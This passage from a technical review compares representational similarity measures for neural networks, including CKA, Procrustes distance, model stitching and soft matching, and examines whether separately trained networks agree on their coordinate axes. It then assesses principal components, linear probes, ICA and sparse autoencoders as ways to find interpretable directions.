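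In the test with misleading word overlap, all 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT and did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. Ding and colleagues computed the representations on ordinary sentences only, but the distances between them still correlated with the differences in accuracy on the misleading sentences. Some of the variation between training runs that counted as noise in the simple check therefore reflects a real difference in behaviour.

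In the tests with antonyms, numbers and corrupted photographs, no measure got above 0.25. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little between these models, or that two sources of randomness at once are harder to account for.

### Broader benchmarks

Two networks can both be right 80 percent of the time but fail on different inputs, so *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compares their outputs on individual inputs as well as their accuracy. The benchmark covers 24 measures and 14 architectures for images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

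Two of its six tests check how similarity correlates with differences in accuracy or in outputs. Three others use groups of networks that should differ because the researchers varied whether some training labels were random, whether the networks could rely on an artificial clue to the right answer, or how heavily the training data was altered. A measure passes these tests if it scores networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The last test checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

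No measure did best on all three kinds of data. Linear CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a rarely used form of neighbour overlap, ranked first for images. It divides the number of neighbours an example has in both representations by the number it has in at least one of them. Procrustes distance was in the top half for all three kinds of data, and Ding and colleagues also consider it consistent.

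The results also depended on whether the researchers scaled the layers to the same size before computing Procrustes distance. In one experiment with BERT, the score for distinguishing networks trained on correct labels from those trained on random labels was 0.86 without scaling and 0.49 with it, where 1 is perfect. For a graph network, the correlation between Procrustes distance and differences in outputs was −0.18 without scaling and 0.63 with it. Overall size evidently carried useful information in the BERT experiment but obscured it in the graph network, so a paper that reports a Procrustes distance should state whether it removed size.

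The benchmark uses only the last hidden layer, and its groups depend on assumptions. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the networks behaved as intended, but acknowledge that two networks with identical behaviour could still work differently inside.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared eight measures on 19 image networks, some of them untrained. They trained a linear readout on each network's activations for 20 data sets and recorded which images it got right and which categories it confused. Then they correlated the similarity of the networks' representations with the similarity of this behaviour:

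| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity measures how well a linear regression predicts one network's activations from another's. Neuroscientists often use it to compare models with brains. Bo and colleagues attribute its poor tracking of network behavior to its flexibility. A regression can predict an untrained network's activations quite well from a trained network's, even though the two networks behave very differently.

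That example also suggests caution about the high values. The behavioural scores clearly separated trained from untrained networks, but hardly separated convolutional networks from transformers. Procrustes distance separated trained from untrained networks best of all the measures, so some of its correlation with behaviour may come from this one easy distinction. Bo and colleagues note that they did not examine finer differences, such as those between networks with different random starts.

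Which behaviour a measure tracks also depends on the inputs. According to *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), CKA on images from many categories mostly reflects agreement about the categories, which any competent classifier has to get right. CKA was highest between the networks with the lowest capacity. Differences between architectures appeared when the images showed only dog breeds. Kornblith and colleagues had found that CKA was about as high within categories as over all images, but they had compared networks of a single design. For networks of different designs, computing CKA within a category as well is worthwhile.

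### Why geometry should predict behaviour at all

Ding and colleagues' probes and Bo and colleagues' behavioural scores come from linear readouts. Harvey and colleagues interpret both CKA and CCA as average agreement between such readouts. A later layer can easily use whatever a linear readout can extract, so this agreement is a plausible proxy for similarity in function. But this interpretation alone doesn't explain why CCA did so much worse than CKA.

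The best readouts from X and Y are identical when the target only separates A from B. When the target also separates C from D, with equal weight, the cosine between the readouts' outputs is 0.86. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the tasks on which two layers agree most and least, and suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis choose particular tasks.

They also show that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably scaled layers is small, their readouts must be close on average over random tasks. The reverse holds only if the difference between the two Gram matrices is concentrated in a few dimensions. It fails for the layers that share one large component and differ in 50 small ones. Once we scale both layers to length 1, the typical distance between their readouts is only 0.07, but their Procrustes distance is 0.82. The maximum for both distances is 1.41. Each of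 the 50 differences is too small to affect a typical readout much, but together they make up a third of the variance.

Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter test. A small distance is good evidence that linear readouts will agree, but a large one may reflect many small differences that few tasks depend on.

### Joining two networks

*Model stitching* directly tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher connects the front half of one trained network to the back half of another through a new layer, usually a linear map with an offset, and trains only that layer on the original task. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as the network that supplied the back half, the researcher concludes that the two representations are functionally similar. Early studies found that networks trained on the same task in different ways could be joined with little loss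 of accuracy.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, show that this conclusion is unreliable. They trained ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they searched the same network for the most similar layer, which should be the layer itself. They also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching layers between networks. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

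| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet-18 | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, trained on the task | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Procrustes distance | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
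| PWCCA | 100 | 100 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Stitching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. It also gave high similarity scores to pairs of layers at opposite ends of a network, which are known to have different properties.

This can happen because the new layer is trained to make the back half classify images correctly. Suppose the front half ends late in a network, where images of each category form a tight cluster. The new layer can then send each cluster to any point that the back half classifies correctly, even if no real image would produce activations there. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise the activations that normally occur in each layer, and found that stitching tends to produce activations outside this range that the back half still classifies correctly.

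Their alternative, direct matching, fits the new layer without labels, to reproduce the activations the back half would normally receive. One can then judge the match by the remaining distance between the activations or by the accuracy of the joined network. Stitching started from this solution and then failed the self-comparison, so training on the task must have caused the failure.

The same table complicates the case for Procrustes distance, which matched only 19 percent of ResNet-18 layers between networks, far fewer than CKA. The formula Balogh and Jelasity give does not scale the layers to the same size, which might account for some of the difference. But a measure can track behaviour well and still be poor at finding corresponding layers.

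### The same function with different representations

All these tests rest on the assumption that networks that behave similarly should have similar representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that this assumption can be false. They study linear networks with two layers of weights, for which they can write down every solution to a task.

Suppose a network has to multiply the first number of each input by 4 and leave the second unchanged, and let the four inputs A to D be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). One network multiplies the two numbers by 2 and 1 in its hidden layer, X, and by 2 and 1 again in its readout. Another multiplies them by 2 and 2 in its hidden layer, Y, and by 2 and 0.5 in its readout. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, but the CKA between X and Y is 0.86.

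Larger networks have much more freedom in how they represent items while computing the same function. Braun and colleagues trained networks to place items in a hierarchy and picked out a perfect solution whose hidden representation, plotted in two dimensions, had the shape of an elephant. The similarities between items in that layer were unrelated to the hierarchy. Networks with identical hidden layers can also compute different functions, because their readouts can differ.

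Ordinary measures can also miss differences in how networks arrive at a solution. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) reports that common measures rate networks trained in the "rich" and "lazy" regimes as highly similar. In the lazy regime, the hidden features stay close to their random starting point and most of the learning happens in the readout, whereas in the rich regime the features adapt to the task. The paper's own measure compares how each network stretches the space around every input. It therefore rates a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up as alike, although the straight-line distances between their points differ.

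Some researchers compare representations without using geometry. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. By this definition, X and Y are fully equivalent, as they are for CCA.

Braun and colleagues prove that ordinary training can't produce anything like the elephant if it also keeps the sum of the network's squared weights as small as possible. The training data then fully determine the hidden layer's Gram matrix, and only a rotation remains free. In the small case, the squared weights add up to 10 for the network with hidden layer X and to 12.25 for the one with Y, so only X and its rotations reach the minimum. This gives some reason to expect comparable representations from networks trained with weight decay, but the proof covers only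 two-layer linear networks at that minimum.

Robustness to noise can have a similar effect if the noise is in the weights. If we add a little independent noise to every weight, the average squared error in the output is about 10 units for the network with X and 12.25 for the one with Y. Noise in the inputs cannot favour X over Y, because the two networks respond identically to every input. Braun and colleagues find more generally that networks robust to noise in the weights must use task-specific representations, and that the pattern persists in their simulations of nonlinear networks.

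A benchmark based on behaviour can therefore show that a measure misses differences in what networks do, as CKA missed the loss of small components in BERT, but it cannot show that a measure is wrong to separate two networks that behave alike. X and Y give the same outputs, but one of them works better than the other when its weights are damaged. A test based only on the outputs of the intact networks would miss this difference and count CKA's score of 0.86 as an error.

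## Do separately trained networks agree on their coordinates?

CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance can't show whether separately trained networks agree on their coordinates, because rotating a layer doesn't change their scores. That requires a measure whose score stays the same when the units are reordered but changes when the layer is rotated.

For layers of equal width, one-to-one matching distance does this. It reorders the columns of one layer to fit the other as closely as possible, and reports the distance that remains:

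$$d(X,Y)=\min_{P}\|X-YP\|_F$$

In one-to-one matching distance, P can be any reordering of the units. The Procrustes distance between the four-input layer X and a copy rotated by 45 degrees is 0, but their one-to-one matching distance is 2.42, which is large relative to the layer's total length of 3.16.

### Matching as a transport problem

Most pairs of networks have layers of different widths, which rules out a one-to-one match. Khosla and Williams solve this by treating the units of one layer as warehouses that ship goods and the units of the other as warehouses that receive them. If the layers have N_x and N_y units, each sender ships 1/N_x of the goods and each receiver takes 1/N_y. The cost of shipping from unit i to unit j is the squared distance between their columns, so it is cheap to ship between units that respond alike. *Soft matching distance* is the square root of the cost of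 the cheapest plan:

$$d_{\text{soft}}(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2}$$

P_ij is the amount that unit i sends to unit j. With two senders and three receivers, each sender has 1/2 and each receiver must get 1/3, so a sender can fill one receiver and send the remaining 1/6 to another. When the widths are equal, at least one optimal plan has every unit send everything to a single partner, even though splitting is allowed. The result is then the one-to-one distance divided by the square root of the number of units, or 1.71 for X and its rotated copy. Standard optimisation software finds the plan without trying every ordering.

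The method can also use correlations. We center every column, scale it to length 1, and find the plan P that maximises the sum of P_ij times the correlation between units i and j. When both layers have the same width, this maximum is the average correlation between matched units.

A simpler alternative, *semi-matching*, pairs each unit of one layer with its most correlated partner in the other, and several units may share a partner. Khosla and Williams point out that a wide layer then tends to look similar to every other layer. For example, suppose layer A contains only X's first unit, layer B contains only X's second unit, and layer Z contains both. Semi-matching gives a score of 1 for A and Z and for B and Z, although A and B are uncorrelated. Soft matching gives 0.5 in both cases, because the single unit in A or B must place half its weight on a unit in Z with which it is uncorrelated.

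### The rotation test

A matching score is hard to interpret on its own. If two layers have similar geometry and use only a few dimensions, many of their units will be correlated whatever axes the networks use. Researchers therefore compute the score again after randomly rotating one of the layers. The rotation preserves the geometry, so any drop in the score must come from the axes. If the axes were arbitrary, the original ones would score no higher than random ones.

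One can also search for the rotation that gives the highest score. If the two networks' axes matched perfectly, up to order and sign, no rotation could score higher than the native basis.

For example, two networks might each have two uncorrelated units of equal variance, with one network's axes rotated 10 degrees from the other's. Matched units then have a correlation of 0.98. The average absolute correlation between matched units is 0.90 after a random rotation and 1 after the best rotation. The native basis, at 0.98, falls between the two, so the networks partly agree on their axes.

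Khosla and Williams also rotate the layer in small steps. Every rotation consists of turns in separate planes, so turning each plane through α times its full angle gives a fraction α of the rotation. If the score falls steadily as α grows, the drop is unlikely to come from one unlucky rotation.

### Image networks

Khosla and Williams applied the test to two kinds of convolutional network, ResNet20 and VGG16. Networks that differed only in their random initialization matched better in the native basis than after rotation, in both early and late layers. The same was true between a ResNet20 and a VGG16, and between networks trained on different photo datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

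Khosla and Williams claim only that the axes of separately trained networks agree more than they would by chance, and they describe the axes as similar, not identical. Brown and colleagues found that networks with different random starts did not arrive at a common set of axes. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true if networks partly share their axes.

A larger study by Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the test to hearing and the brain. As de Varda and colleagues summarise it, vision networks, sound networks and the sensory areas of the cortex match one another better in their native bases than after rotation. The match in the native basis also came much closer to the match under the best rotation than it does in language models.

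Using a measure that is sensitive to rotations can change the conclusions about which model resembles the brain. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with brain scans of four people who each saw the same 1,000 pictures. Linear regression gave similar scores to all the classifiers and to all three high-level visual pathways. Soft matching, which is sensitive to rotations, gave higher scores to the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition. Within that pathway, it gave higher scores to convolutional networks than to transformers.

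The researchers consider this result more sensible because it agrees with what neuroscientists already believed about the pathways. But the preference for convolutional networks may only reflect the choice of layer. They used each network's second-to-last representation, which in a vision transformer comes from the residual stream, where no nonlinear function fixes the axes. The transformer might contain equally brain-like features that don't lie along single coordinates.

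### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues ran the rotation test on the residual streams of 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Three were Mamba models, which do not use attention. The researchers fed each model 627 sentences and averaged the activations over the words in each sentence, leaving out the first word fragment because its enormous activations would have inflated the results.

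They used semi-matching. For each target unit, they used one part of the sentences to find the most correlated unit in the other model, then measured that pair's correlation on held-out sentences. The flaw of semi-matching matters little here, since rotating a layer doesn't change its width.

| Target | Native basis | Random rotation | Comparisons in which the native basis did better |
|---|---|---|---|
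| Units of another language model | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 | 12 of 12 |

Between language models, rotation lowered the score by an average of 0.021 (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), or about 8 percent of the native score. The drop was about as large for two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random starts as for models from different companies, although the two copies matched better overall, at 0.30. Sharing a design and training data evidently made their geometry more alike without making them agree more on the axes.

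All 12 comparisons involve Pythia-160M, so they are not independent, and if that model's axes were unusual, this would affect every comparison. The average gain of 0.021 could also reflect either a small gain in every unit or a large gain in a few. For example, the average would be 0.021 if one unit in 20 gained 0.42 and the rest gained nothing.

For the brain comparison, de Varda and colleagues used scans of the language network, a set of regions in the left hemisphere, from nine people reading sentences. Rotation lowered the match by 17 percent in one experiment and 27 percent in the other. With all language voxels included, the correlations in the two experiments were 0.044 and 0.047 for the native basis, 0.037 and 0.036 for a random rotation, and 0.057 and 0.067 for the best rotation. The native basis was therefore about a third of the way from a random rotation to the best one. The correlations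 are tiny partly because the recordings are noisy. Even the voxels selected for their reliability correlated with themselves at only about 0.1 on average from one session to the next.

In a third comparison, the target was a property that a person can name, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is.

| Property | Native minus random | Score of the best rotation | Models in which the native basis did better |
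|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on made-up words | 0.038 | 0.68 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 0.78 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct category ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 0.59 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 0.58 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 0.60 | 9 of 12 |

The best rotation was far better than the native basis for every property and every model. De Varda and colleagues got the scores in the table by fitting a single rotation to all the properties together. Fitting a separate rotation to each property gave nearly the same scores, so the improvement doesn't depend on each property having its own rotation.

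This is not very surprising, because the properties amount to only 23 target columns and the models have many hundreds of axes, so one rotation can point a different axis at each target. For properties like these, searching for the best rotation is much like training a set of linear probes. A high score shows that the model represents the property along some direction, and the much lower score in the native basis shows that this direction is usually not a coordinate axis.

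De Varda and colleagues trained linear readouts for all these properties and measured the kurtosis of the readout weights, which is high when most of the weight is on a few units. In every model, kurtosis was also higher in the native basis than after random rotation. They suggest that concentrating a property in fewer units reduces interference between properties, but they did not test this.

They call the axes "partially canonical", though the results vary considerably in strength, from a third of the possible gain for brain responses to a small fraction of the possible gain for grammatical sentences.

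### The gap grows during training

To check whether something in the architecture makes the axes agree, de Varda and colleagues followed pairs of Pythia models through training. The two models in a pair had the same size, between 14 and 410 million parameters, but different random starts and a different order of training data. Before training, the native basis was better than a random one by 0.003 on average, which is not distinguishable from zero. By the end of training, the difference had grown in all five pairs, to between 0.009 and 0.017 depending on model size.

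Most of the increase came after the first 60 billion word fragments of training text, and the gap was still growing at the last checkpoint. These pairs also partly address the worry about Pythia-160M, since four of the five don't include a model that size.

In the two largest network sizes, agreement on geometry, measured by the similarity of the distance tables, rose throughout training. But the matching score, which measures agreement on axes, peaked within the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps, fell, and only partly recovered. Rotation-invariant measures alone would have shown only steady convergence.

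### Nine copies of Pythia-70m

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares nine copies of the language model Pythia-70m, trained from different random starts, and describes their residual streams as uniformly random rotations of one another.

The comparison uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a model that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. When a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy of Pythia-70m was applied to the other copies, its reconstructions of their activations from the third layer's output onwards were worse than predicting the average activation every time.

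The remedy was to fit a Procrustes rotation between the two copies on one batch of text and apply it before the autoencoder. The reconstructions then explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance. This is strong evidence that the copies have similar geometry in different axes. It is also useful, because a dictionary trained on one copy can be used on another after a single matrix multiplication.

Rotation explained only part of the difference between the copies. If it explained all of it, undoing the rotation should make each dictionary entry active on the same text in both copies. Undoing it raised the correlation between these activation patterns from nearly 0 to between 0.25 and 0.44, still far from 1.

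### How random is the rotation?

The preprint's statistics do not support its stronger claim, that the rotation is a uniformly random one. One of its tests measures how far the fitted rotation R is from the identity matrix:

$$\|R-I\|_F^2=2d-2\operatorname{tr}(R)$$

With d = 512 dimensions, a random rotation has a trace near 0, so its distance from the identity is about √1024, or 32. The average over all comparisons was 31.99. But a reordering that moves every unit to a new position also has a trace of 0 and a distance of exactly 32, so this distance can't distinguish two networks with randomly rotated coordinates from two networks with identical units in a different order.

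A large random reordering of the coordinates would very probably pass the next test too. That test compares the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations, and the eigenvalues of such a reordering are also spread almost evenly around the unit circle. The reported p-values of 1.000 suggest a problem with the test. It assumes independent observations, and if that assumption held, truly random rotations would give p-values scattered between 0 and 1. But the eigenvalues of a rotation are spaced more evenly than independent draws, so the test can hardly ever reject.

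Of the reported statistics, only the distance from R to the nearest reordering bears directly on whether units have counterparts. It was 29.6, which means that the entries of R for matched units averaged 0.14. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* attributes the drop from 32 to the search itself, since the best of many reorderings fits even a random matrix to some extent, but it gives no value for random matrices. A rough estimate for them is 29.7 to 29.9, depending on whether the matching ignores signs, so the fitted rotations may be slightly closer to a reordering than random matrices are.

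The two studies are therefore compatible. De Varda and colleagues included two copies of Pythia-70m in their training analysis, whose five pairs ended with gaps of 0.009 to 0.017. If the average matched entry of R rose by 0.014, the distance to the nearest reordering would fall by only about 0.24, which nobody would notice without a control on random matrices. Both sets of results fit the description "to a first approximation, a random rotation", but the rotations don't seem to be "uniformly random", because the gap appeared in every pair.

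The autoencoder can evidently fail even when the axes have changed only partly and are not random. The preprint also compared one copy of Pythia-70m early in training with the same copy at the end. The fitted rotation was at a distance of 16.81 from the identity, which corresponds to an average diagonal entry of 0.72, so most coordinates still resembled their earlier versions. The autoencoder's reconstructions were still worse than predicting the average.

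The preprint's autoencoder results also fit badly with random rotations. With a separate autoencoder trained on each copy, the best-matching dictionary directions had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 without any rotation. If the axes were randomly rotated, the best match among 4,096 directions would typically reach only about 0.16. The preprint treats the high cosine as a misleading measure of universality but doesn't explain how it arises. It could be an artefact, for instance if the autoencoders started from the same random dictionary and many entries hardly changed during training.

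### Why hard tasks might fix the axes

Yamins and Nayebi give a reason to expect agreement on axes in some parts of a network. They formalise the *contravariance principle*, the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and so the more alike any two solutions will be.

They measure difficulty by the smallest number of nonlinear units a layer needs for a network of a given design to reach a given error. As explained earlier, if two networks agree up to a linear map on both sides of a nonlinear function, the units the task requires must match one to one. This does not explain why the networks should agree up to a linear map.

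A second theorem, on *zippering*, assumes linear agreement only at the final layer. If the networks represent the same function there and no unit in the layer below is redundant, the units in that lower layer must match too. The argument repeats layer by layer back towards the input. The name comes from an experiment on AlexNet-like classifiers with different random starts, in which linear agreement was high before each nonlinear function, dropped after it and recovered at the next layer.

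Real networks agree only approximately, and errors can grow on the way back. For networks that meet the theorem's conditions, the share of units in layer r that match with an accuracy of at least θ is

$$\text{share matched}\;\ge\;1-\frac{e^2\prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d_r},$$

where e is the mismatch at the final layer, d_r is the width of layer r, and each L_ℓ limits how much the error can grow in one step back. Suppose e²/d_r is 0.0001, we require an accuracy of 0.9, and the error can double at each step. The theorem then guarantees that 96 percent of units match one layer back, 84 percent two layers back and 36 percent three layers back. Four layers back, it guarantees nothing. The units may still match there, but the theorem can't show it, and Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the constants for any real architecture.

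The theorem also assumes that the networks are *minimal*, meaning they have no redundant units, and that training doesn't lead to certain exceptional weight settings. These settings would have probability zero if weights were spread evenly over all possibilities, but training doesn't choose weights that way. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge both gaps, but argue that large models may be closer to minimal than their size suggests, since adding capacity together with data and computing power keeps improving them. This evidence is indirect, because a larger model could improve and still contain many redundant units.

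In transformers, the theorems apply to the MLP units and, in a modified form, to attention heads. They do not apply to the coordinates of the residual stream, where the theory predicts agreement only up to a linear map. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain the negative result of Kapoor and colleagues (2025), who looked for shared axes in the residual stream of vision transformers.

The theory broadly fits the evidence. Agreement on axes is clearest in convolutional networks, whose units pass through a nonlinear function, and weak in the residual streams of language models. But the theory doesn't explain why the residual streams agree at all. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a coordinate of the stream may reflect the behaviour of a few MLP units that write strongly to it, and that Adam's separate treatment of each weight may contribute. If so, the rotation test should show a larger gap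 for MLP units than for the stream, and the coordinates that agree most should be those dominated by a few MLP units.

### Matched units with a low CKA

The theorems don't determine how many copies of each unit a layer contains, and duplicated units change the CKA score. Suppose two networks both use uncorrelated features a and b of equal variance. One layer has ten units for a and one for b, and the other has one for a and ten for b. A linear regression predicts either layer perfectly from the other, but linear CKA is 0.20.

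Soft matching does no better, at 0.18, because it has to match nine of the eleven units in each layer to a unit for the other feature. Semi-matching gives 1 because it lets several units share a partner. That is a flaw when layers differ in content, but it is desirable if duplicates should not count.

Yamins and Nayebi show that one can split the similarities between examples into a core that the task determines and a remainder that comes from copies and rescaling. Their theorems apply to the core, but the remainder can dominate the raw score, so a low CKA is poor evidence against linear agreement. They propose ways to remove the remainder before computing CKA or RSA. They also prove that when linear CKA is nearly perfect, a rotation and a single scale factor will fit one layer closely to the other, which makes a very high CKA good evidence of linear agreement.

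Yamins and Nayebi predict from this that linear regression should track behaviour better than CKA does among networks that perform well. Bo and colleagues found the reverse. Yamins and Nayebi reply that this comparison included many networks that had random filters and performed poorly, and that their theory does not apply to such networks. Repeating the comparison on only well-trained networks would test the prediction.

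They also suggest that neuroscientists stop searching for the right measure, since on hard tasks linear agreement and agreement on units are equivalent. Their theorems don't fully support this advice. It doesn't hold for raw CKA, as their own results show, or for the residual stream, where two models can agree up to a linear map and still have almost unrelated coordinates.

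## What can be interpreted instead of raw coordinates?

If single coordinates of the residual stream carry little meaning, an analyst can look for more meaningful directions in the same space. Rotating a layer preserves its information, so the analyst needs a criterion for choosing one set of directions over the others. Depending on the method, the criterion may be variance, a label, statistical independence or sparsity, but none of these guarantees that the directions match those the network uses.

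### Principal components

Principal component analysis identifies directions by their variance. This works for the four-input layer X, where the λ values are 8 and 2 and the first component is clearly the old unit 1. In layer Y, both values are 8, so every direction has the same variance and any two perpendicular axes are equally valid principal components. Software will still return one pair, but which pair depends on rounding errors. Exact ties are rare in real data, but if two variances are close, a slightly different sample of inputs can rotate the components by a large angle.

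Principal components need not match any concept, even when their variances are clearly different. Suppose a layer stores two independent features, each with variance 1, along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The principal components are (0.89, 0.45), with a variance of 1.6, and (−0.45, 0.89), with a variance of 0.4. The first measures the sum of the two features and the second their difference, so neither tracks one feature alone. Principal components are always at right angles to each other, so they cannot match both features, whose directions are not at right angles.

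### Linear probes

A linear probe gets its direction from labeled data. For example, we can label sentences as negated or not and train a linear classifier on a layer's activations. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the layer contains information about negation, but the network may not use it. Suppose the next layer weights X's units by 3 and 0, so that it receives 6, −6, 0 and 0 for the inputs A to D. A probe on X can still separate C from D perfectly, although all later layers receive the same input for both.

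The probe's weights can also differ from the direction in which the network stores the feature. In the layer with features along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a probe with weights (1, −0.75) reads the first feature and ignores the second. But adding (1, −0.75) to the activations would raise the first feature by 1.56 and lower the second by 0.94. Steering a model along a probe's weights may therefore change more than the labelled property.

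High accuracy can also come from the probe itself. With 1,000 units and 1,000 examples, a linear classifier can normally fit any labelling, even a random one, so only accuracy on new examples is informative. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* leaves probe accuracy out of its tests of mechanistic claims because that accuracy depends partly on the probe's capacity.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited this capacity by allowing each probe to use only k neurons. They varied k to study how many neurons a feature is spread over. With k = 1, the probe tests a single coordinate.

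### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) needs no labels. It assumes that each activation vector is a linear mixture of statistically independent sources and estimates those sources. It can recover them only if at most one has a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and even then it cannot determine their order, sign or scale.

The restriction comes from the shape of a Gaussian cloud. Two independent normal sources with a variance of 1 have the joint density

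$$p(x_1,x_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x_1^2+x_2^2}{2}\right).$$

The density depends only on the squared distance from the centre, which a rotation doesn't change. The rotated cloud therefore has the same distribution as the original, and its coordinates are again independent and normal, so we can't recover the original axes however much data we have.

Now suppose each source is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The points form the four corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Rotating them by 45 degrees moves them to (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The new coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because whenever one is non-zero the other is zero. The rotation also raises the kurtosis of each coordinate from 1 to 2, closer to the Gaussian value of 3. Mixing independent sources generally makes them look more Gaussian, so many versions of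 ICA first rescale the data to equal variance in all directions, then search for the rotation whose coordinates look least Gaussian.

ICA could separate the two features that principal components mixed up, provided they are independent and not both Gaussian. Features of language often aren't independent. For instance, accented letters are more common in French text than in English. Standard ICA also can't find more sources than the layer has units.

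*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) applies a similar idea to weights instead of activations. It projects a neuron's weights onto the model's vocabulary, which gives one number per word fragment. These numbers have high kurtosis for neurons that encode a single coherent concept, so the method searches for rotations that raise their kurtosis.

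### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers think language models store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow for this by learning a dictionary with many more directions than the layer has units. For an activation vector h, an SAE computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

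Each entry of z is nonnegative and measures how strongly one dictionary direction is active. These directions, usually called *features* or *latents*, are the columns of W_dec. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ resemble h while keeping most entries of z at zero. The oldest variant penalises the sum of the entries, while a newer one, TopK, keeps only the k largest.

A sparsity penalty can determine the choice of axes. Suppose we give layer X a dictionary of four directions, one each way along both axes. Input A at (2, 0) then needs one active entry with a value of 2, and all four inputs together need four active entries with a sum of 6. If we rotate the dictionary by 45 degrees, the reconstruction is just as exact, but A needs two entries of 1.41. The total rises to eight active entries with a sum of 8.49, so the penalty is lower for the original axes. The rotation matters because X's inputs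 lie along two lines. If they were spread equally in all directions, as in a round Gaussian cloud, every rotation of the dictionary would do equally well.

If sparsity fully determined the directions, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same ones. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, though it compared only two seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement between two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs received the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

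They then paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 percent were shared. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared.

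Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with the older penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, which may explain part of the earlier optimism.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream and looked for a match for each feature in the other 95 runs, again requiring a cosine of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. The table also includes other types of SAE trained on the same layer.

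| SAE type | Active features per word fragment | Variance explained, % | Stable, % | Unstable, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on the sum | 91 | 85.6 | 76.4 | 0.6 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6 | 71.6 | 2.8 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |

The older type is more stable, but it needs almost three times as many active features as the smaller TopK model to explain about the same variance. More training didn't solve the problem for TopK, because the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion word fragments. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an SAE can function well without having reproducible features.

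### Unstable features in a stable subspace

The unstable features mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Removing stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation.

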